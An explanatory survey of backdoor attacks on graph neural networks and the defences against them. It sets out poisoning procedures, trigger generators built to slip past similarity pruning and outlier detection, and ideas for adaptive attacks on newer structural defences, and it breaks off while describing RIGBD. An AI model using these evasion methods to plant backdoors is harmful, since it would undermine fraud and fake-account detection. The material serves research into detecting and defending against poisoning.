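# Defences against backdoors in graph neural networks, and how they hold up against adaptive attackers

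## How a backdoor gets into a graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as users and their friendships or papers and their citations. It computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, and uses these representations to make predictions. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in the model. The model then treats ordinary inputs much as a clean model would, but when the attacker attaches a small pattern, called the trigger, to a node or a graph, it outputs a label that the attacker chose beforehand. GNNs help to detect fraud, malware and fake accounts, so fraudsters and owners of fake accounts have a motive to attack them. The first attacks date from around 2020, and researchers have since developed defences as well as attacks that get past them.

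### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and two matrices describe it. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, listing that node's features. If each node is a scientific paper, its features might record which words occur in the paper.

GNNs work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the current representations of its neighbours, aggregates them, and passes the result through learned weights. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor*, list the mean, the maximum and attention (a learned weight for each neighbour) as ways to aggregate. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016).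 One layer, in the form that *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (2019) spells out, computes

$$H^{(t+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(t)}\,\Theta^{(t)}\right)$$

The matrix $H^{(t)}$ holds the node representations after $t$ layers, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-loop at each node, so that a node also receives its own features. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, self-loops included; it scales down the messages to and from nodes with many edges. $\Theta^{(t)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For a single node $i$, the update is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours $N(i)$:

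$$h_i^{(t+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{h_j^{(t)}\,\Theta^{(t)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\right)$$

A typical classifier stacks two such layers, so its prediction for a node depends only on what lies within two edges of that node. Neighbours carry much of the information. On the citation network Cora, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy for the GCN and 55.1% for a network that uses only each node's own features. A backdoor exploits this dependence on neighbours, since anyone who can add a neighbour to a node can add a term to its sum.

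In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node from that node's final representation. In graph classification, the model pools all the node representations into one and predicts a single label for the whole graph. To detect fake users, a platform can classify each user as a node in one large network, or extract each user's circle of contacts and classify it as a separate small graph.

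### Poisoning, step by step

Most attackers insert the backdoor through the training data. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure for node classification.

The attacker begins by choosing victim nodes in the training graph, usually at random and within a budget, since every extra victim raises the risk of discovery. (UGBA, the attack that Dai and colleagues propose, picks representative nodes instead.) Next comes the trigger, often a group of three new nodes, which the attacker links to each victim. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) puts the change into matrix form:

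$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & C^{\top} \\ C & B \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ F \end{pmatrix}$$

$B$ records the edges among trigger nodes, $C$ the edges from trigger nodes to existing nodes, and $F$ the trigger nodes' features. The attacker chooses $B$, $C$ and $F$ and leaves $A$ and $X$ unchanged. On a social network, this means opening fake accounts and connecting them to a user, which is far easier than changing the friendships of other people's accounts.

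Each victim must also carry the target label, the class that the attacker wants triggered nodes to receive. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker overwrites the victim's true label. This is plausible because, as Dai and colleagues note, many labels for malicious accounts come from user reports, which anyone can file. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes no labels and poisons only nodes whose true class is already the target. Checking the labels therefore reveals nothing wrong, but the model can often classify these victims correctly from their own features, so training does less to make it rely on the trigger.

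The defender then trains the model in the usual way. In effect the training minimises

$$\sum_{i \in V_L} \ell\big(f(G_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i \in V_P} \ell\big(f(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big)$$

where $V_L$ is the set of honestly labelled nodes, $V_P$ the set of victims, $G_i$ the neighbourhood of node $i$, $a(G_i, g_i)$ the same neighbourhood with trigger $g_i$ attached, $y_t$ the target label and $\ell$ the classification loss. The defender has no way of seeing that there are two sums. All the labelled nodes look like one training set, and the cheapest way to fit the second part of it is to associate the trigger with the target label.

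At test time the attacker can attach a trigger to any target node, including nodes that joined the graph after training. The attacker does most of the work only once, which is an advantage over conventional attacks that search separately for the best edges to add or delete for each target. The computation needed for that search can grow with the square of the number of nodes.

### What the attacker and the defender know

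In the usual threat model, the attacker can read the training graph, attach triggers and labels to a limited number of nodes before training, and attach triggers again later. The attacker does not know the architecture of the defender's model, so they tune the triggers on a surrogate, typically a two-layer GCN, hoping the triggers transfer. Yang, Li and Li's survey would class this as a grey-box attack, which falls between white-box attacks, where the attacker controls the training, and black-box attacks, where the attacker can only query the model and alter some of the data.

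The defender owns the model and can inspect every weight, but has only the poisoned graph to learn from. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender does not know which nodes are victims, which belong to triggers, or which label is the target. Checking the labels by eye helps little, because a node's true class is seldom obvious from its features and edges in the way that a cat is obvious in a picture labelled "dog".

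### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes or graphs that the model assigns to the target label. Yang and colleagues leave out nodes whose true class is the target, since the model would classify many of those correctly without a trigger. An ASR slightly above zero does not necessarily mean that a backdoor survives, because ordinary mistakes also send some nodes to the target class, especially when there are few classes.

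Clean accuracy is accuracy on test nodes or graphs without a trigger. A defence that lowers it makes the model less useful, and a defender with some trustworthy validation data may notice an attack from the drop it causes. For example, when Yang and colleagues ran the GTA attack on Cora with no defence, it reached an ASR of 97.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.9%.

These experiments repeatedly use four graphs. Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks, while Flickr links images whose descriptions share properties. All four are homogeneous, with one type of node and one type of edge, unlike heterogeneous graphs, which mix several. The table's graph sizes, accuracies on unpoisoned graphs and victim counts come from Dai and colleagues, who averaged accuracy over three GNN architectures.

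| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | Accuracy, no attack | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | about 1,400 | 7 | 83.1% | 10 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 84.9% | 40 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 46.4% | 80 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 65.5% | 160 |

Some papers report roughly twice as many edges for the three citation networks, apparently because they count each link in both directions. A clean accuracy of 45% on Flickr does not suggest that the model is damaged, since an unattacked model scores barely higher.

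The usual protocol hides 20% of the nodes during training. It later adds triggers to half of these to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and leaves the other half clean to measure clean accuracy. The attacker poisons the graph formed by the remaining 80%, only a small part of which has labels. Ten poisoned nodes on Cora are therefore few compared with its 2,708 nodes, but more significant compared with the two or three hundred that have correct labels.

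### Fixed and generated triggers

The simplest attack uses the same trigger in every graph it alters. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) presents such an attack for graph classification, now known as SBA ("subgraph-based backdoor attack"). Its parameters are the trigger size $t$ (the number of nodes), the density (the share of the $t(t-1)/2$ possible edges that exist) and the poisoning intensity (the share of training graphs that the attacker alters). The attacker first generates one random subgraph of the chosen size and density. To poison a training graph, the attacker picks $t$ of its nodes at random, replaces the connections among them with those of the subgraph, and sets the graph's label to the target. The attacker later inserts the same subgraph into test graphs.

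Zhang and colleagues preferred a random subgraph as the trigger because one in which every node connects to every other would be easy to search for. Triggers from models that imitate natural networks worked less well, probably because they resemble ordinary subgraphs and are harder for the GNN to distinguish. On 1,481 contact networks of Twitter users, a large trigger of about 19 nodes, or 30% of the average graph, produced an ASR of 90% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.03. Later work adapted SBA to node classification, where the fixed subgraph usually consists of a few additional nodes with random features.

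*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed pattern with a generator that produces a trigger tailored to each victim graph. The attack, GTA, first encodes the part of the graph where the trigger will go. One learned function then connects trigger nodes whose transformed encodings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and another produces the nodes' features. Training alternates between adjusting the model so that it still represents clean graphs as the original did and adjusting the generator so that triggered graphs receive representations close to those of the target class.

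In the original version of GTA, the attacker tampers with the parameters of a pre-trained GNN, rather than poisoning a training set, and releases the model for others to fine-tune. Later comparisons mostly run GTA as data poisoning, with the generator trained against a surrogate model, and defences for node classification are tested against this version.

How much does tailoring the trigger help? Dai and colleagues compared two versions of SBA with GTA on OGB-arxiv, using three-node triggers, random victims and no defence:

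| Victims | 80 | 240 | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp, ASR | 0.06% | 1.7% | 10.8% | 34.5% | 75.5% |
| SBA-Gen, ASR | 0.08% | 18.1% | 32.1% | 54.3% | 85.9% |
| GTA, ASR | 37.4% | 62.4% | 72.4% | 82.7% | 94.8% |

With 80 victims, the fixed triggers achieve nothing, while GTA succeeds in more than a third of cases. The exact values deserve some caution because another table in the same paper reports 61.0% and 70.8% for the two SBA versions with 2,400 victims, under what should be the same settings. Results differ even more across papers. On Flickr, Dai and colleagues found an ASR of 0% for SBA with 80 victims, while Yang and colleagues found 90% with 160. GTA has a higher ASR than SBA in both papers.

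The table also mixes two effects, since GTA's triggers are both optimised and tailored, and SBA's are neither. Xi and colleagues separated them by adding a baseline that optimises a trigger's edges and features but uses the same trigger everywhere. On a network of Bitcoin transactions, this baseline reached an ASR of 68.6%, against 89.7% for GTA, so tailoring alone added 21 percentage points. On small molecule graphs the gap could be much narrower (95.5% against 98.0% in one setting), perhaps because these graphs have less local variety to adapt to.

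Xi and colleagues call their triggers "adaptive", and the usage has spread. For example, *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) concerns triggers that suit the size and features of each graph. Security researchers also call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of attack by letting the attacker train a trigger generator against a copy of their own defence model. The two senses are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes defences look stronger than they are. GTA's triggers differ from victim to victim, but its generator is not designed to make them hard to detect, so stopping GTA does not show that a defence can withstand an adaptive attack in the second sense.

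### How much influence a trigger needs

Any trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the true class from the victim node and its clean neighbours. Suppose that the victim and its four neighbours each contribute +1 to the score for the true class, and that the model switches to the target label when the total falls below zero. Without a trigger, the total is 5. If three trigger nodes contribute $-x$ each, the prediction flips when $5 - 3x < 0$, that is, when $x$ exceeds 5/3. With only one trigger node, $x$ must exceed 5. The attacker therefore needs many trigger nodes or strong ones, and needs more or stronger ones when the victim has more clean neighbours.

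In an actual GCN, the weights in the sum slightly favour the attacker. Suppose each of the four neighbours has seven edges and the single trigger node has only its edge to the victim. With self-loops included, the formula gives each neighbour a weight of about 0.14, the victim itself 0.17 and the trigger node 0.29. The threshold for $x$ drops from 5 to about 2.6 because the trigger node has no other connections.

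The size of $x$ depends partly on the features the attacker gives the trigger nodes and partly on the weights the defender's own training fits to them, so restrictions on the features can limit an attack. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is why GTA reached only 69.1% on a network of Facebook pages, where every feature is either 0 or 1.

Yang and colleagues based a defence on the premise that an attacker needs many trigger nodes, a few very influential ones, or some combination of the two. Their measurements on Cora fit this premise reasonably well. They used DPGBA, an attack from *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) whose trigger features resemble those of ordinary nodes, with ten victims and no defence. One trigger node acting alone was often enough, but as the trigger grew from one node to five, the attack success rate rose from 74.8% to 97.3% and clean accuracy fell from 83.0%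 to 79.3%.

In the same experiments, clean-label poisoning weakened the attack with one trigger node but not with three. With one node, restricting DPGBA to victims that already belonged to the target class cut the ASR from 74.8% to 53.7%. With three, the clean-label version reached 94.3%, compared with 92.4% for the dirty-label version. These are averages of five runs on one small graph, without error bars, so the two-point difference could easily be chance, but the 21-point drop with one node is less likely to be.

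## Pruning dissimilar edges and removing outlier nodes

A trigger must outweigh a victim's clean neighbours, and an attacker who optimises only for strength tends to produce trigger nodes that look unlike the rest of the graph. Two early defences exploit this. Prune deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and outlier detection (OD) deletes nodes that are unusual for the graph as a whole. Either one can stop GTA, but Dai and colleagues proposed Prune together with UGBA, an attack that gets past it, and *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* applied OD to earlier attacks before presenting DPGBA, which gets past OD.

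### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

Prune relies on homophily, the tendency of edges to join similar nodes. Papers mostly cite work on related subjects, so the two ends of a genuine citation usually share some vocabulary. For every edge, the defender computes the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors:

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two nodes' feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The defender deletes the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity and trains the model on the rest. The resulting cut-off is about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on PubMed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv.

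Deleting the edge to a trigger doesn't remove the victim node's false label, so a stricter version, Prune+LD ("label discarding"), also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of every deleted edge.

GTA is an easy target because its generator minimises only the attack loss. When Dai and colleagues plotted edge similarities on OGB-arxiv, the edges around GTA's trigger nodes had much lower similarity than clean edges. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a related quantity, the cosine similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, the average was 0.83 for clean nodes and −0.10 for GTA's trigger nodes. On Cora, where even genuine neighbours have little in common, the averages were 0.18 for clean nodes and −0.12 for trigger nodes.

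In tests by Dai and colleagues, Prune cut GTA's ASR from 89% to 0% on Flickr and from 75% to 0.01% on OGB-arxiv. On Cora and PubMed, GTA's ASR was still 18% and 28% after pruning, but most of that is probably ordinary error rather than the backdoor, since the two versions of SBA also ended up between 17% and 22% on these graphs.

Even without an attack, Prune lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, though not on PubMed. Nearly all the edges it deletes are genuine. Pruning a tenth of Cora's 5,429 edges removes about 540, whereas ten triggers of three nodes, each attached to its victim by one edge, add at most 40.

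With 2,400 victims on OGB-arxiv, Prune reduced GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%, but SBA-Gen's only from 70.8% to 31.2%. SBA-Gen presumably survived better because its trigger features are more plausible: it draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes' features. This hints that attackers might respond to pruning by making trigger features resemble those of real nodes.

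### UGBA: triggers that resemble their victims

UGBA keeps the idea of a learned generator and adds a penalty for dissimilar edges. The generator is a small neural network that takes a victim's features as input and outputs the features of the trigger nodes and the edges among them. The attacker trains it to minimise

$$\sum_{i \in V} \ell\big(f_s(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{i \in V}\; \sum_{(j,k) \in E_i} \max\big(0,\; T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\big)$$

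The first sum is the attack loss, which is small when the surrogate model $f_s$ assigns the target label $y_t$ to triggered nodes. In the second sum, $E_i$ contains the edges inside the trigger and the edge that attaches it to node $i$. An edge adds to the loss only if its similarity is below the threshold $T$. Once every edge reaches the threshold, training can focus on lowering the attack loss. The sums run over all nodes in the training graph, not just the victims, because the generator must later produce suitable triggers for nodes it has never seen.

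The surrogate also has to be retrained as the triggers change, since the real model will train on them. The attacker therefore updates the surrogate five times on the poisoned graph for each update of the generator.

Dai and colleagues varied $T$ and found that the attack worked against Prune+LD once $T$ exceeded the defence's cut-off, which was 0.2 on PubMed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. An attacker who does not know the cut-off can still compute the similarity of genuine edges in the training graph and set $T$ accordingly. The defender's cut-off is harder to adjust. Pan and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.16 for UGBA's trigger nodes on Cora, against 0.18 for clean nodes, and 0.80 against 0.83 on OGB-arxiv. A cut-off high enough to catch such triggers would also remove a large part of the genuine edges.

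UGBA's other addition is a method for choosing victims. Random selection can waste the budget on several nodes that are nearly alike, when one of them would have taught the model the same thing. The attacker first trains a GCN on the available labels to obtain a representation $h_i$ of each node. They then group the nodes of each non-target class into clusters by the k-means algorithm and score every node by

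$$m(i) = \|h_i - h_c\|_2 + \lambda \deg(i)$$

where $h_c$ is the centre of the node's cluster, $\deg(i)$ the number of its neighbours and $\lambda$ a weight. A node near the centre is representative of many others. The degree term steers the attacker away from well-connected nodes, because a false label on one of these would mislead the model about its many neighbours as well, and the drop in clean accuracy could expose the attack. (The paper's text calls for the nodes with the highest scores, but its reasoning requires the lowest.) The attacker takes an equal number of victims from each cluster.

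The table gives ASRs from Dai and colleagues, averaged over three GNN architectures with five runs each.

| Attack | Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | None | 90.3% | 86.6% | 88.6% | 75.0% |
| GTA | Prune | 17.6% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GTA | Prune+LD | 18.4% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | None | 97.0% | 92.3% | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| UGBA | Prune | 98.9% | 92.9% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
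| UGBA | Prune+LD | 95.3% | 93.1% | 96.8% | 91.0% |

Neither version of the defence does much against UGBA. The lowest ASR under plain Prune was 90.3%, on Flickr, but this average is unstable. The ASR was about 99% or higher on two architectures but 72% on the third, a graph attention network, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points.

UGBA did far worse against Prune+LD without its similarity penalty. When it kept the penalty but used random victims, its success rate was lower and varied more from run to run. The penalty therefore helps the triggers get past the defence, while the choice of victims lets the attacker succeed with few victims (160 on OGB-arxiv). The triggers can also be small. With a single trigger node on OGB-arxiv, UGBA reached 83% success with no defence, 78% under Prune and 65% under Prune+LD. With two nodes, it reached at least 94% against both defences.

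### Removing nodes that are hard to reconstruct

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length, and so does UGBA's penalty. An attacker can therefore give a trigger node more influence by scaling up its features, without lowering the similarity. Suppose that a victim has the features (1, 1, 0) and the attacker gives the trigger node (10, 10, 0). The similarity is 1, the maximum, so Prune will never delete the edge. Yet in a GCN's first layer, this trigger node contributes ten times as much to the victim's sum as a neighbour with the victim's own features and the same number of edges.

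*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* reports that UGBA's generator does produce such vectors. In its two-dimensional projection of PubMed's node features, the triggers of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean nodes. Its explanation is that a model learns to associate an outlier with a label more easily than it learns a subtle pattern, so a generator trained without a constraint against producing outliers drifts towards them.

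OD looks for exactly these nodes. It uses DOMINANT, an autoencoder for graphs, which compresses each node into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the node's features and edges from the code. The defender trains it on the poisoned graph without any labels. Since most nodes are clean, the autoencoder becomes good at reconstructing common patterns and stays bad at rare ones. If $r(i)$ is the reconstruction error of node $i$, the rule is

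$$\text{delete node } i \text{ if } r(i) > \tau$$

with $\tau$ set so that 3% of the nodes exceed it. The defender trains the GNN on the remaining graph, then keeps the autoencoder and $\tau$ fixed and applies the same rule to new nodes at test time. This second round of deletion matters because it can remove a trigger at the moment of use, even if the model learned the backdoor from victims that slipped through during training.

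In the paper's experiments, OD reduced the ASR of both GTA and UGBA to 0% on all four graphs. It also affected accuracy on unattacked graphs less than Prune did, changing it by at most 0.2 points. The exact zeros are a little surprising, since ordinary classification errors alone should put some of PubMed's nodes in the target class. Counting every removed trigger as a failed attack would explain them.

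OD had almost no effect on SBA, because SBA's trigger features either come from real nodes or follow their statistics. But even without a defence, SBA's two versions had ASRs of only 35% and 45% on Cora and 0% on Flickr. At this point, attackers seemed to have to choose between strong triggers that OD would delete and inconspicuous ones that rarely worked.

### DPGBA: triggers that look like typical nodes

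DPGBA is an attempt to have both. Its generator has the same form as UGBA's, but the attacker trains it together with a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell trigger nodes from real ones. The complete objective is

$$\min_{\theta_g}\, \max_{\theta_d}\;\; L_T + \alpha L_D + \beta L_E$$

where $\theta_g$ are the weights of the generator and $\theta_d$ those of the discriminator. The term that keeps triggers in distribution is

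$$L_D = \sum_{i \in V_s} \log f_d(i) \;+\; \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

Here $f_d$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a node is real, $V_s$ is a set of real nodes and $g$ runs over the triggers. The discriminator raises $L_D$ by giving real nodes values near 1 and triggers values near 0. The generator lowers it by producing triggers that the discriminator scores as real. Attackers borrowed this method from generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images in much the same way. DPGBA updates the discriminator 20 times for every generator update, so the generator always trains against a reasonably good discriminator.

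The choice of $V_s$ matters because real graphs contain outliers. If the discriminator learned to accept them, the generator could imitate them and OD would still delete the result. DPGBA therefore runs DOMINANT on the clean graph and keeps only nodes whose reconstruction error is below the mean plus a margin (one standard deviation on Cora and a hundredth of one on the other graphs). The attacker thus picks the nodes to imitate with the same autoencoder that the defender uses. This makes DPGBA an adaptive attack on OD in the strict sense, although the generator does not optimise the autoencoder's error directly.

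Hiding a trigger makes it harder for the victim model to learn, and the other two terms compensate for this. $L_E$ acts on embeddings, the representations that the surrogate computes just before it predicts a label:

$$L_E = -\sum_{i,j} S(\tilde z_i, \tilde z_j) \;-\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in V_t} \log \frac{S(\tilde z_i, z_j)}{S(\tilde z_i, z_j) + \sum_{k \in V_L \setminus V_t} S(\tilde z_i, z_k)}$$

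Here $S$ is cosine similarity, $\tilde z_i$ is the embedding of node $i$ with a trigger attached, $z_j$ is the embedding of a clean node, $V_L$ is the set of honestly labelled nodes, and $V_t$ is the subset of $V_L$ with the target label. The first part pulls the embeddings of all triggered nodes together, which is only possible if the trigger dominates each node's original information. The second part pulls these embeddings towards the target class and away from the other classes.

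$L_T$ is the usual attack loss with each node weighted by $e^{-p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the surrogate currently assigns to the target label. The weight falls from 1 at $p_i = 0$ to about 0.37 at $p_i = 1$, so training concentrates on the nodes that are harder to attack.

OD did little against DPGBA on a GCN, lowering its ASR from 97.7% to 94.4% on Cora, from 92.3% to 91.2% on PubMed, from 98.8% to 96.0% on Flickr and from 95.6% to 93.2% on OGB-arxiv. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the triggers' reconstruction errors were close to the average for clean nodes. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* also tested five other graph outlier detectors, and none reduced the ASR on any graph by more than 3.4 points, so the generator had not merely learned to evade DOMINANT.

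Without the discriminator, the attack worked as well as before on an undefended model, but OD eliminated nearly all of it. Without $L_E$, the attack was weaker with and without the defence. Setting the weights also involves a trade-off. On Flickr, a larger $\alpha$ made the triggers less effective when there was no defence, and the paper advises attackers who expect OD to raise $\beta$ along with $\alpha$. Still, hiding the triggers takes only modest extra computing. Training the attack on OGB-arxiv took 61 seconds, compared with 42 for UGBA and 38 for GTA.

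### Each attack against the other defence

UGBA answers Prune, and DPGBA answers OD. Pan and colleagues ran all the combinations while testing a defence of their own, CoGBD. They used a two-layer GCN, three-node triggers and more victims than the original papers on some graphs (40 on Cora and 160 on PubMed). These are the ASRs:

| Attack | Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
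| GTA | None | 99.8% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| GTA | Prune | 20.6% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GTA | OD | 59.6% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | None | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| UGBA | Prune | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| UGBA | OD | 0.0% | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA | None | 96.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| DPGBA | Prune | 20.8% | 40.7% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| DPGBA | OD | 94.1% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.9% |

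UGBA's attack success rate stays at 93% to 100% against Prune, and DPGBA's stays at 94% to 99.6% against OD. But OD cuts UGBA's success rate to between 0% and 23%, as one would expect from UGBA's long feature vectors. More surprisingly, Prune, the older and cruder defence, stops much of DPGBA on three of the four graphs.

The reason is probably that DPGBA's discriminator checks whether a trigger node looks like a typical node, and a typical node can still differ from its neighbours. An ordinary paper on one subject would stand out in the reference list of a paper on another. Pan and colleagues' similarity measurements support this on the citation networks, where DPGBA's trigger nodes had an average similarity to their neighbours of 0.07 on Cora, 0.004 on PubMed and 0.09 on OGB-arxiv, compared with clean averages of 0.18, 0.26 and 0.83. Flickr is an exception, because Prune barely affected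 the attack there even though the triggers averaged −0.10 against a clean average of 0.32. The measure covers all of a trigger node's neighbours, including other trigger nodes, so it may be a poor guide to the one edge that matters, the link to the victim.

A defender could run both defences. On these figures, the combination would probably stop UGBA everywhere and weaken DPGBA on every graph except Flickr, though the graph would lose the nodes and edges that each defence wrongly deletes. An attacker could respond by training a generator with both penalties. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* took a step in this direction by adding UGBA's similarity penalty to DPGBA, and the modified attack reached 89% to 95% under Prune. The paper also reports results under OD, but they are identical to those of DPGBA without the added penalty, so it is unclear whether any single set of triggers got past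 both defences. A trigger can in principle resemble its victim and be typical of the graph at the same time, but it is unknown how strong the attack would remain.

OD's figures for GTA, 60% on Cora and 40% on PubMed, conflict with the zeros in the original paper. The fixed quota may be one factor. On Cora, 40 victims with three trigger nodes each make 120 trigger nodes, but 3% of the poisoned training graph is only about 70 nodes, so a defender who follows the 3% rule cannot delete them all before training. The quota cannot be the whole explanation, because UGBA used as many trigger nodes and OD reduced it to 0%. Still, a weakness of both the 3% rule and Prune's 10% is that they delete a set share of the graph regardless of how much of it, if any, the attacker has poisoned.

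The UGBA and DPGBA papers built these defences to demonstrate a flaw in earlier attacks, and neither paper repaired its defence after the new attack got through. Prune could, for instance, compare the length of feature vectors as well as their direction, which would close the gap that UGBA exploits. On Cora, it may be even simpler to check for feature values other than 0 and 1. Each real node there has a 0 or 1 for every word in a dictionary, while the generators of UGBA and DPGBA output arbitrary numbers, and neither paper describes rounding them. Prune and OD are therefore fairly easy tests for an attack to pass.

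### Judging the structure instead of the features

UGBA and DPGBA both disguise a trigger mainly through its features. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Defense* (2025) introduced TCF ("topological coarse-to-fine"), which ignores features and examines only how nodes connect. It works in three stages.

The first stage screens every node with three quick tests:

- Local spectral moments summarise the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix around a node. In practice they reflect how many short walks start at the node and return to it, so they respond to triangles and other small loops.
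- Colour rarity comes from the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure, a classic method for comparing graphs. Each node receives a "colour" that depends on its own initial colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. A node with a colour that few others share has an unusual pattern of connections.
- Ego-density measures how many of the possible edges within a node's immediate circle exist, and expresses this as a number of standard deviations from the average.

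TCF merges the three results into a p-value, roughly the probability that a clean node would look at least this unusual, and flags nodes for which it is small enough. A standard way to obtain such a value is to rank a node among $n$ clean reference nodes:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference nodes at least as unusual}\}}{n + 1}$$

If the node is clean and comparable to the reference nodes, the chance that $p$ is 0.05 or lower is at most 5%, whatever the size of $n$. This property is called finite-sample control of the false-positive rate, and it is the main difference from the quotas of Prune and OD. The defender chooses what share of clean nodes they are willing to flag, and the number of flagged nodes then depends on how many are unusual. The guarantee does not limit how many triggers the tests miss, and it becomes less reliable if triggers have contaminated the reference nodes.

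In the second stage, a detector that also uses only structure looks more closely for triggers. The defender has no known triggers to train it on, so TCF generates compact subgraphs to serve as examples. It uses two standard network models: small-world graphs, which have tight clusters and a few long-range links, and preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to those that already have many edges. The other half of the training data consists of clean neighbourhoods.

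TCF's third stage checks whether a suspicious subgraph affects the model's prediction. It temporarily deletes the subgraph, runs the model again, and makes the deletion permanent only if the node's predicted label changes. This preserves genuine structures that are merely unusual. Prune has no comparable safeguard, and most of the edges it removes are harmless.

On Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, TCF typically reduced the ASR of three recent attacks to below 5% while maintaining clean accuracy. These results suggest that existing triggers can be detected by their structure, even when their features resemble those of clean nodes. That is plausible, since neither UGBA's similarity penalty nor DPGBA's embedding loss discourages unusual connections. However, the abstract of *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Defense* does not mention an adaptive attack, and Prune and OD looked just as effective before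 attackers optimised against them.

An adaptive attacker could add a penalty for rare edge patterns to the generators of UGBA and DPGBA, which already choose the edges inside a trigger. UGBA penalises dissimilar features in much the same way. The attacker could also use a single trigger node. A node with one edge has no internal structure to detect, and a citation network contains many papers with a single link. UGBA's 83% with one trigger node on OGB-arxiv indicates that this attack could still be fairly strong.

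The label check would be harder to avoid at test time, because the trigger is meant to change the predicted label. During training, clean-label poisoning might avoid the check. The victims already belong to the target class, so the model may well predict the same label after TCF deletes the trigger, and TCF would then restore the trigger.

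## Random edge dropping, and triggers hidden in node features

TCF's last stage deletes a suspicious subgraph and checks whether the node's predicted label changes. An older defence, RIGBD, applies much the same test to every node and needs no prior description of what a trigger looks like. It deletes edges at random, runs the model again and looks for nodes whose predictions change sharply (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, 2024). RIGBD stopped GTA, UGBA and DPGBA in the paper's tests, but it fails against SPEAR, an attack that adds no edges and hides the trigger in the victim's own features. CoGBD, which Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, is meant to cover both kinds of trigger.

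### Deleting edges at random

A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so its prediction for a victim node should change sharply when the edge to the trigger is removed. Removing an ordinary neighbour usually has little effect. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for the DPGBA attack on OGB-arxiv by removing each node's neighbours one at a time.

Testing edges one at a time is slow because the model has to run again for every neighbour of every node. On OGB-arxiv this took 42.56 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten runs on graphs with edges dropped at random. An attacker can also defeat the single-edge test by attaching the trigger with two edges, since removing either one leaves the other in place.

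RIGBD instead deletes every edge independently with probability $\beta$, runs the model on what remains, and repeats this $K$ times. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$. Each node's "prediction variance" is the sum

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i, p_i^k\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{c} p_i(c)\,\log\frac{p_i(c)}{p_i^k(c)}$$

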